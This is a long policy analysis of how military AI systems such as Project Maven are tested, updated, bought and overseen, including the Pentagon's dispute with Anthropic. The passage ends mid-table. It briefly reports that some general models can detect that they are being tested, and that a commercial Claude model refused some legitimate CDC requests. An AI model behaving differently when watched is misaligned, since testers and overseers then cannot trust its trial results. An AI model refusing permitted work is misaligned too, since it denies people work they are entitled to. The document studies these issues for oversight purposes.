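There is a reasonable case that armed forces already have the methods they need. Engineers have never been able to test a missile against every possible target, so they have long relied on samples, independent testers and limits on use. Some of the trouble with AI comes from not applying these methods, as Assaad and Dorsey complain. Kapusta and colleagues observe that AI developers often ignore the existing literature on safety and risk. A ministry would probably gain more by insisting on an independent operational test for every targeting aid than by waiting for a new theory of testing.

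Existing methods still need changes where they rely on the assumption that a small modification has a small effect, or that a system will behave as it did in its trial until a part wears out. Assaad and Dorsey therefore want to amend testing rather than discard it. The changes needed are fairly clear: hidden test sets, comparisons between versions, trials that measure people and software together, and approvals that expire when the system or its surroundings change. These extend familiar practice, and a competent test team could start on them now, but each takes time that a programme with monthly releases may not have.

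General-purpose models are harder to test. The same language model may draft a supply request and summarise a file on a possible target. Testers cannot draw a representative sample of its tasks because nobody knows what staff will ask it to do. Some recent general models can also detect signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial may be a poor guide to behaviour in service.

A programme can overcome much of this difficulty by testing a particular use instead of the model. If staff may use the model only to summarise maintenance logs for one type of aircraft, testers can collect 3,000 past logs, have mechanics check the summaries and calculate a bound on the error rate. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them. The result would not apply to target files, so the software should refuse those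 until someone has tested that use as well.

This works less well for agents that plan and carry out many steps across several programs, because each step changes the conditions for the next and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall among the Pentagon's categories of autonomy. Testers can still check the barriers around an agent, for example by trying 3,000 times to make it send an order without an officer's approval. Such a test is worth doing, but it cannot show that the plan the officer receives is sound.

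## What changes a system after fielding, and who decides

Testers approve one version of a system for one use, and both can change within months of fielding. Assaad and Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, describe learned models as changing after deployment. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish models that engineers retrain at intervals from those that learn while in use, and add that performance can also fall because a sensor degrades or the incoming data shift.

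The table applies these distinctions, and some others, to the camera that warns a base of approaching vehicles.

| Change | What someone has to decide | Signal that should prompt the decision | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting shifts but the model stays the same, as when snow covers the road | Whether to keep relying on the camera, limit its use, retrain it or switch it off | It misses more of the vehicles that guards or radar have seen | The army relies on a test result that no longer applies |
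| Engineers retrain or update the model | Whether the new version may replace the old one, and where | A new version is ready | The newest version enters service because it is the newest |
| A vendor replaces a model it hosts on its own computers | Whether the new model is good enough for this use | A notice from the vendor, or different answers to the same stored pictures | Users work with an untested model and may not know it |
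| Operators find a new use, such as aiming mortars at whatever the camera detects | Whether to permit it, and which tests and legal reviews it needs | New users, a link to a weapon, or output that feeds a different decision | A shortcut becomes routine |
| The model learns in service | Whether to allow learning, from which data and within what limits | Its score on a fixed set of pictures moves | The model in service drifts away from the one testers approved |

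It is unclear whether any armed force has fielded a system that learns in operation. Kapusta and colleagues treat such learning as a risk to manage but give no example of a fielded system that does it. In published accounts of Project Maven, probably the best-known American military AI programme, developers retrain models and then release them, though a secret system could work differently.

### Project Maven, from video to targets

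Maven has gone through all the other changes in the table. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up on 26 April 2017 with a two-page Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake. Work allowed the technology to spread to other intelligence tasks if it succeeded, but did not mention choosing targets. He put the team under a steering group that included the Pentagon's lawyers.

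Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran Project Maven and had its algorithms working on drone video in Somalia by the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that the special operators there found the algorithms useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered and distracted the analysts. The team sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. During a later raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, although more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

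Maven's move to targeting began in 2020, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested whether the Maven Smart System, a new platform built by Palantir, could help its artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reconstructs the move from interviews with the people involved. Cukor had been writing about how to connect intelligence with operations since before Maven existed. He found allies in General Michael Kurilla and Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, and together they redirected money and effort that the intelligence community had expected to use for analysis. Their contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, which made the change easier. They refined the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire.

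Assaad and Dorsey's phrase "intention creep" only partly fits Maven. Soldiers did experiment, but senior officers chose the new use, funded it and judged it by how efficiently the Corps found and struck targets.

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An official who had approved software for watching video would have had no reason to ask whether 72 seconds was enough to decide on a target.

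After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, up to 267 in one day. Kraus writes that the Corps called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was directly fighting Russia. A rule requiring a new review whenever a system began to produce "targets" might have missed them because of that name.

Use of Maven has kept widening. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, a period that included the strikes on Iran. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting as further uses. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Harper's conference that operators take the process developers give them and "reconstruct" it. He meant this as praise, and the changes are often improvements,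 but they also mean the people who built and tested the system may not know how a unit now uses it.

### Which reviews followed

Responsibility for Maven has changed almost as often as its purpose. From about 2022 the Pentagon divided it among the AI office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, and the under secretary for intelligence. On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to bring the Maven Smart System under the AI office and make it a "program of record", with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. He promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

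Before that, a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, had tested the algorithms throughout development. The Pentagon's inspector general had also issued two reports, a classified evaluation in November 2019 and DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). In the second, inspectors found that the team had supervised its contractors well but had not written down its procedures, which the team then did. The inspectors were examining contracts, so their report doesn't show whether the new use was safe or lawful.

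It is unclear whether military lawyers reviewed Maven again when it moved to artillery targeting. The lawyers on Work's steering group may have had a chance to ask for a new review. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and its budget is classified. Manson's account gives some reason for concern, because she said Cukor told his team not to break the law but "didn't mind so much" if they broke policy. Many of the rules on changed systems, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are policy.

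Official descriptions are also out of date. In October 2026 GAO described Maven as software that detects objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, which is roughly what it did in 2017. GAO may have meant only the NGA's image-recognition programme, which shares the name. Even so, a member of Congress reading this description would not learn that Maven also helps commanders choose a weapon for a target.

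A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could in theory become a platform for command and control (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Forces would then target directly from it, whereas today it proposes targets for people to review. The official called that "a big deal". The change would be easy to miss because users would see much the same map on the same screen.

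### A sound update, step by step

Retraining is easier to control than a new use of the system, because engineers know when they have retrained a model. To illustrate the procedure, suppose the drone-image aid from earlier sections, which flags missile launchers for an analyst, has found 95% of launchers since the summer, and then autumn fog arrives.

The unit first monitors the aid for misses by driving vehicles disguised as launchers past its drones 40 times a week and counting how many the aid flags. With a 95% detection rate, the aid should miss about two a week.

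Next, the programme needs a trigger, a threshold agreed beforehand at which someone must act. Suppose the trigger is five misses in a week. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set it off in about one week in 20. If the fog has cut the detection rate to 85%, the trigger will catch the fall in about 74% of weeks, and within two weeks about 93% of the time. A trigger of four misses catches it in 87% of weeks but raises a false alarm about once every seven weeks. These figures treat the 40 passes as independent, but passes in the same fog are not entirely independent.

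Maven's users have relied less formally on their own observations. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. Other operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This works well for errors people can see, such as a lorry labelled as a tank, but much less well when the algorithm misses a launcher nobody knew was there.

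Once the trigger is reached, an officer limits the aid to clear weather while engineers retrain it. They collect pictures taken in fog, have people label them, and set some aside for testing.

The regression test checks whether the new version has become worse at anything the old one did well. Suppose testers run both versions on 2,000 stored pictures of launchers:

| | Old version finds | New version finds |
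|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 pictures | 1,900 (95%) | 1,940 (97%) |
| 200 desert pictures | 190 (95%) | 150 (75%) |
| 1,800 other pictures | 1,710 (95%) | about 99%, or 1,790 |

The overall score has improved, so a summary showing only the top row would support immediate release. After that release, a unit in the desert would miss a quarter of the launchers it encountered.

The officer named in the plan therefore needs the results for each condition before approving anything. The officer might reasonably approve the new version for the foggy region and keep the old one in the desert. Someone then has to check that each unit is running the right version, as Kapusta and colleagues recommend.

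The army then releases the new version in stages. At first it runs beside the old one, and engineers compare the two sets of flags without showing analysts the new flags. Next, one unit uses it, and the rest follow if that unit finds no serious fault.

If a fault appears, the army needs to be able to restore the previous version. The Pentagon's checklist on Tradewind AI calls for programmes to prepare ways to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. To roll back, the unit needs the old model along with the threshold and instructions that went with it. The unit also has to restore the limit to clear weather, because the old model still does not work in fog.

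The last step is to record what changed, which data the engineers used, how both versions scored, who approved the release and which units received it. Under the Pentagon checklist, programmes should also report near misses to a shared repository. Maven's inspectors gave a practical reason for keeping such records, which is that undocumented procedures make lapses more likely as staff leave and the programme grows.

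### When the model belongs to someone else

Much of this procedure is harder to follow when the model runs on a vendor's computers or only the vendor can retrain it. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". Anthropic had wanted contract terms barring uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had refused.

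*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's view that the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better and found Grok much faster, but neither remark is about error rates. If a model wrongly summarises a file on a possible target, a faster model just delivers the mistake to the commander sooner. The Pentagon may have run thorough regression tests that Michael did not discuss, but the benefits he cited would not be enough to approve a replacement.

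Michael also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model. With several models, a commander has a fallback if one fails or its vendor withdraws it. Each added model also requires more testing, because a prompt or display that works well with one model may produce different errors with another.

### Withdrawing a system that still works

A system that still works but no longer suits its setting is harder to notice than one that breaks. Suppose a refugee camp opens on the road to the base. The warning camera still detects every vehicle, as required, but approaching vehicles used to be unusual and now most likely carry families or aid. The software has no fault, but guards who respond to the alarm as trained may endanger civilians.

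Maven has had several withdrawals, made by very different people. Operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms. Google decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. The removal of Anthropic's models in 2026 comes closest to retiring something that still worked, though the misfit was with the Pentagon's contract terms rather than with battlefield conditions.

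None of these people had the job of asking whether the system still fitted its setting. If an operator switches off one screen, other units will keep using the software. A programme manager can withdraw it everywhere but may lose a budget as a result. It would be better to let any commander suspend a system locally and at once, and to have an official who does not depend on its success decide whether to retire it. Under the Pentagon checklist, a system should have a "sunset plan" with conditions under which it is retired automatically. For the camera, one condition could be that most approaching vehicles are civilian. A junior officer would then not have to argue against a system that everyone else considers a success.

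Withdrawing a system also requires a fallback. Maven's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that forces used to analyse data. Fewer systems are easier to learn and maintain, but a commander who doubts Maven may find that the older tools are gone and nobody remembers how to work without it. Units could guard against this by running some exercises with Maven switched off.

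### Continuous review and bounds on change

Assaad and Dorsey suggest continuous or repeated legal reviews. The objection is that such reviews would hold back useful updates, and Maven's history lends this some support. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven became so successful "because it has very little structure", and that it probably would not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. She worried that its new status as a program of record might squash the innovation.

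Maven's growth shows that people want to use it, but it is poor evidence that they make few mistakes with it. Probasco herself noted that the lack of structure also caused problems. Because Maven was not a program of record, the armed services had not provided formal training or enough computing power.

Delaying an update can do harm, though, as can releasing it without review. If the launcher aid encounters 100 launchers a day, a fix that raises detection in fog from 85% to 95% finds ten more of them daily, so a 30-day review would leave 300 undetected that the new version would have flagged. Releasing the same version in the desert without review would lose 20 detections a day until someone noticed.

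Much of the disagreement goes away if monitoring is continuous and full review is not. Software and test vehicles can check performance every week at little cost, and lawyers and senior officials need to return only when a change exceeds bounds they have agreed in advance. For the launcher aid, the approval might set these bounds:

- The aid only flags vehicles for an analyst, who seeks other evidence before anyone proposes a strike.
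- It looks for the same types of launcher, in the same regions.
- On pictures the developers have never seen, it finds at least 95% of launchers overall and at least 90% in every listed condition.
- It flags no more than 2% of other vehicles.

An update within these bounds could be released as soon as it passed its tests. The version that finds only 75% of launchers in the desert would need a further decision, and so would any plan to send flags straight to an artillery unit, even if the model were unchanged. The directive on autonomous weapons sets no threshold for when a changed weapon needs a new senior review, and bounds like these would also provide one.

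Bounds can fail in at least two ways. If a rule allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can take the aid from 95% to 85% without breaking it. Testers should therefore always compare a new version with the one officials originally approved. Officials can also draw the bounds so widely that nothing falls outside them. Maven's contracts deliberately left room for a change of direction, which served the Corps well but removed an obvious point at which someone would have had to ask permission.

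In an emergency, a commander could release a version outside the bounds for a limited period, such as 14 days, while testers and lawyers examined it. The system would automatically revert to the old version unless they approved the new one. This would suit a response to a sudden change in enemy jamming or camouflage. It would be much less suitable for a new use of the system, because reverting to the old version would not undo any strikes already carried out.

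Under bounds like these, developers could have corrected Maven for bad weather as quickly as they did, but using it for artillery in 2020 would have required a new approval. The Pentagon might well have granted it, given how much the Corps gained, but an identifiable official would have had to decide that software built to analyze video was ready to help select targets.

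## What the buyer controls and what the vendor keeps

An official can insist on a new approval before video software helps to select targets, but only if the contract lets the government see, test and refuse changes. Buyers settle those rights when they purchase a system, often years before anyone needs them. Each procurement decision leaves some control with the buyer and some with the vendor. The table shows what could be at stake when an army buys the camera that warns a base of approaching vehicles. A model's "weights" are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

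| Decision | If the army keeps control | If the vendor keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask for | The army states how many vehicles the camera must detect in snow | The vendor demonstrates what its camera already does well |
| Product or service | The army runs its own copy of the software | The vendor runs it and charges every year |
| Who owns the data and weights | Another firm can retrain the model on the base's pictures | Only the vendor can retrain it |
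| Who may test | Testers use pictures the vendor has never seen | The army relies on the vendor's scores |
| Who approves a new version | A named officer compares it with the old one | It arrives when the vendor releases it |
| What the system may be used for | The law and the army's own rules set the limits | The vendor's terms add more |
| When to walk away | The army can take its data to a competitor | The army has to start again |

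Much of the public evidence on how officials make these decisions comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Auditors studied 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. The four military purchases were an Air Force chatbot, the Army's shared AI infrastructure, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, and Maven. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the results don't show how common any problem is.

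Officials at these agencies and the Department of Commerce described six difficulties: finding experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, buying fast enough to keep up with AI, writing requirements and contract terms, testing before and after purchase, and predicting costs.

### Deciding what to ask for

An agency may look for a vendor to meet a need, or a vendor may offer it a product. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, for example, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not required. GAO found that agencies can get improvements sooner this way, but without contract terms on AI they risk unexpected costs and a model that becomes less reliable.

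Maven began with a real military need, but its officials told GAO that, to move quickly, the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements. They then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on, and they are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. Open-ended contracts helped soldiers find new uses for Maven, but they also seem to have weakened the government's control over its vendors.

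Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred contracts they could negotiate, revise and sign quickly to ones with fixed requirements. A buyer can offer much of this flexibility by specifying the result and leaving the method open. For example, the army could require the camera to detect 95% of vehicles in snow without specifying what kind of model to use.

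*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes how the American services approach the problem differently. The Air Force has a non-binding guidebook, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that advises teams to define a problem before they look for a solution. Programme offices follow it unevenly. The Navy builds on a government-owned software factory, so it keeps control of the basic design, but other services would have to rework the results. The Army usually buys AI as part of a particular vehicle or aircraft, so two programmes may pay for similar software that doesn't work together.

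### Product or service

Most of the contracts in the 13 cases were for services, in which the vendor continuously supplies AI capabilities. GAO says service contracts are often the better choice because AI systems, as US law defines them, keep learning from new data and so need constant assessment.

That reasoning does not fit every system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found it undisputed that the Claude models on Pentagon systems are static once installed. A static model still needs regular checks, but the buyer could do them itself or pay an independent tester. Buying a service makes most sense when the vendor does ongoing work the army cannot do, such as retraining the camera for a new region.

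A service also carries a fee that may last as long as the equipment. One proposal for the XM-30's targeting software would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Over twenty years that would exceed $10 billion, not counting the vehicles themselves. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper licence, which it could do because the vehicles did not yet depend on that vendor. A buyer who asks about the licence fee only after designing the vehicle around the software will find it much harder to refuse.

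### Data, licences and the right to test

Several officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. An algorithm may be of little use without suitable data, and an army that owns its labelled pictures can use them to train another vendor's model. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures, it did not secure certain data rights in the contract, so it could not share the results with the state and federal partners who needed them.

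Military licences can have the same effect. Courtney explains that the Pentagon often accepts a vendor's commercial terms, which may restrict software to one programme, group of users or setting. If the Navy wants to use a model that the Air Force has bought, lawyers may first have to read the contract. He proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy what any part buys. Vendors would probably charge more for such a broad right, and some might refuse it. He expects fewer vendors to compete under the clause, and doesn't estimate the cost of his wider plan.

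Buyers can lose testing rights just as easily. FEMA bought another AI tool, which helps draft disaster plans, through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. It then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. White House guidance from April 2025 asks agencies to test products before committing to them and throughout their use, with data that the vendor cannot see. Maven's officials similarly gave several vendors small contracts and tried their products before making larger purchases.

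One military service may give little weight to another's tests, even good ones. Courtney gives the example of software that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not be required even to read the Air Force's evidence. He proposes sending a standard file with every model, listing its training data, known weaknesses, borrowed components, results under simulated attack and the government's rights to each part. The list of components could prevent unexpected costs, because some freely available models have licences that prohibit government use.

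### Approving a new version

How a buyer installs a model largely determines who decides when it changes. The California court found that when Anthropic supplies a new Claude model for Pentagon systems, the department and the cloud companies that host the model run their own tests before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic does not supervise those tests and cannot alter the model or switch it off afterwards. A buyer who uses a model through the vendor's public service may have none of these protections.

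That control delays deployment. Courtney reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, although the January 2026 strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release.

He suggests matching the review to the risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Aids to intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them, and targeting software would need a full assurance case. This is sensible, but the level of review depends on how a system is labeled. Maven began as an aid to intelligence analysis and became a targeting tool, so under this scheme someone would have had to notice the change and move it to the stricter category.

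### The integrator

Contract rights are of little use unless someone understands both the model and the unit that will use it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls the people who connect the two "integrators". They may be project managers, lawyers, engineers or display specialists. Developers often know little about military operations, and senior users seldom understand how a model works. Integrators tell developers how people will use the system and help users interpret and question its output.

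When this role is weak, people may not realize that what they know is important. The guards at a base may know that ice forms on the cameras every January, and the developers may know that their training pictures contain no ice, but nobody is responsible for putting the two facts together.

Müller and colleagues describe a real case of technology adopted without integrators. Senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an imminent military operation in Yemen, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had saved the wrong number for a contact. The encryption worked, but a specialist might have warned that an ordinary phone, which updates its contacts automatically, was unsuitable for the purpose, although this is easier to see afterwards.

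In the main example, which is hypothetical, a government wants to use an off-the-shelf language model to help it decide whether to go to war. The integrator first asks whether any such model is fit for this, then investigates the model's training data, records its inputs and outputs, watches for updates and prepares a way to shut it down. If the safeguards are too strict, a minister who finds the approved version annoying may secretly use the public one, which has no safeguards.

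The minister can do this because users usually outrank integrators. An integrator may keep quiet about a fault for fear of dismissal, or speak up and lose the argument. Müller and colleagues therefore want armed forces to treat integration as a safety-critical job rather than a junior technical one.

*Integrators at War* (2025 preprint) distinguishes integrators from systems engineers, whom it describes as coordinating purely technical expertise. That is a narrow view of systems engineering. NASA counts personnel and procedures as parts of a system, which would make much of the integrator's work ordinary systems engineering. A programme has to assign this work to someone, whatever their job title.

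GAO's interviews support the general point, although nobody has compared programmes with and without strong integrators, and a decision to go to war differs from buying a camera. Officials at all five agencies had trouble getting access to technical experts, and one team at Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. Who employs the integrator also matters. If the vendor does, then when the contract ends the buyer may lose much of what that person learned about the unit.

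### The dispute with Anthropic

A vendor can also keep some control over how the buyer uses the product. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

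That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then extended the demand to every contract for AI services, all of which must permit "any lawful use".

The government rejected vendors' restrictions but denied wanting to do what these particular restrictions prohibited. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesperson said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The immediate dispute was therefore less about the Pentagon's stated plans than about whether a company could limit them by contract.

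Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

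On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract wording.

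Michael had made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum, arguing that the company could disable or alter its model during a war, wanted an approval role in operations and had become hostile in the press. He later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

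### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue there concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the judge held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could get into installed models, had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, and was left arguing that it could not trust the company.

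On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by that law. At the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that an unpredictable model from a vendor the government did not trust could be enough of a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

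The rulings can partly coexist because the laws differ, but they conflict on the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

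Neither ruling settles who should set limits on military AI. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor, so it could always have declined Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere. The lawsuits are about the penalties that went beyond that.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about authority and dependability. Commanders answer to elected leaders, and Congress can change the law, but voters cannot remove a company's managers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. An officer under attack cannot stop to work out what a supplier meant by "autonomous". A force that uses models from five vendors might also have to follow five sets of rules.

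Vendors' safeguards can also block legitimate work, and a military unit might not have time to wait for a fix. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the judge found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its product fails and should not have to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law might protect people less than it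 appears. Anthropic had also stated its limits in advance, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

Both sides could overstate what a contractual limit does. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or enforce its terms technically, so the limits gave it no way to shut Claude off during an operation and protected the public only as far as the Pentagon was willing to comply.

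The two limits also call for different kinds of decision. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly an engineering question that independent testers can examine, and the answer may change with the next model. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question that no test can answer. Congress could settle it for every vendor, whereas Anthropic's terms bind only its own customers.

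A contract for "any lawful use" allows the Pentagon to try a model in a new role, but it is not evidence that the model works there. A buyer could insist on that freedom and still require the vendor to list the uses it has tested and the failures it knows about. A commander could then use the model for something not on the list, but would know that the vendor had not tested it for that use.

### Walking away, and buying on expected progress

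A buyer needs to be able to drop a vendor's product even when the two have no dispute. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk. The software had not yet entered production, and officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That was a sound reason to stop, but they did not write down what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

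GAO found that none of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. FEMA's staff had noticed that their damage-assessment model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, but had not documented this for colleagues who might use the same contract. Officials at every agency said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four agencies, including the Pentagon, agreed to start collecting lessons systematically.

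These cases offer only limited evidence about officials who buy a weak product because they expect it to mature. Some purchases lacked clear requirements, which would make it hard to tell whether a product had improved, but Maven's officials gave speed as the reason. GAO does not report that anyone in the 13 cases bought a system expecting it to get better by itself, and the suicide-prevention team judged its software on current performance. Expecting progress can also make a buyer more careful. A senior GSA official compared today's AI vendors to early search engines such as AltaVista, which Google overtook, and warned agencies against committing themselves to a vendor that could be overtaken in the same way.

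The Anthropic dispute does not supply the missing evidence either. Amodei said that some uses were beyond what current models could do reliably, and the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses anyway. It may have expected better models, or wanted to keep vendors from deciding which lawful uses to allow.

A contract can state the expectation that a product will improve. For example, the army could pay now for a camera that works in daylight and agree on a price for night detection, due only when the camera passes the army's own test. If the vendor misses a set deadline, the army keeps its data and can invite a competitor. An official who believes the product will improve can sign such a contract even though that belief may prove wrong.

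## Whether oversight bodies can check the decisions

An official who expected a product to improve may be slow to notice that it hasn't, so a ministry also needs people outside the programme to check. The Pentagon has three bodies that could do this for AI, and auditors reported on all of them in 2026. The division that writes guidance on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The council in which the armed services compare problems had gone for months without a meeting. The office that oversees operational tests of weapons had lost about half its civilian posts.

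### The office for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, which the department turned into 64 planned efforts in 2022. The chief digital and AI office writes the guidance. The armed services and defence agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, apply it to their own projects.

GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 reported that officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An incomplete list is a basic problem for oversight bodies because they cannot ask about projects that nobody has reported.

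In April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared, 29 of the 64 efforts were still unfinished. The count does not show whether the 35 finished efforts include the most important ones. One of the first efforts that components completed was naming or hiring someone to lead the rest.

The division in charge of the work has been understaffed throughout. A 2023 memorandum gave it ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 it had filled three of them, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring.

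The Responsible AI Working Council has been the permanent forum for these questions since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what other components were doing while it built its own system of governance. Regular meetings might have solved both problems with little effort. The council now meets again, but it still has no charter setting its purpose or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

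### One project from each of ten components

From 12 June to 14 August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal with intelligence, imagery and weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included target-recognition software and AI agents.

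| What GAO asked about | What the ten components answered |
|---|---|
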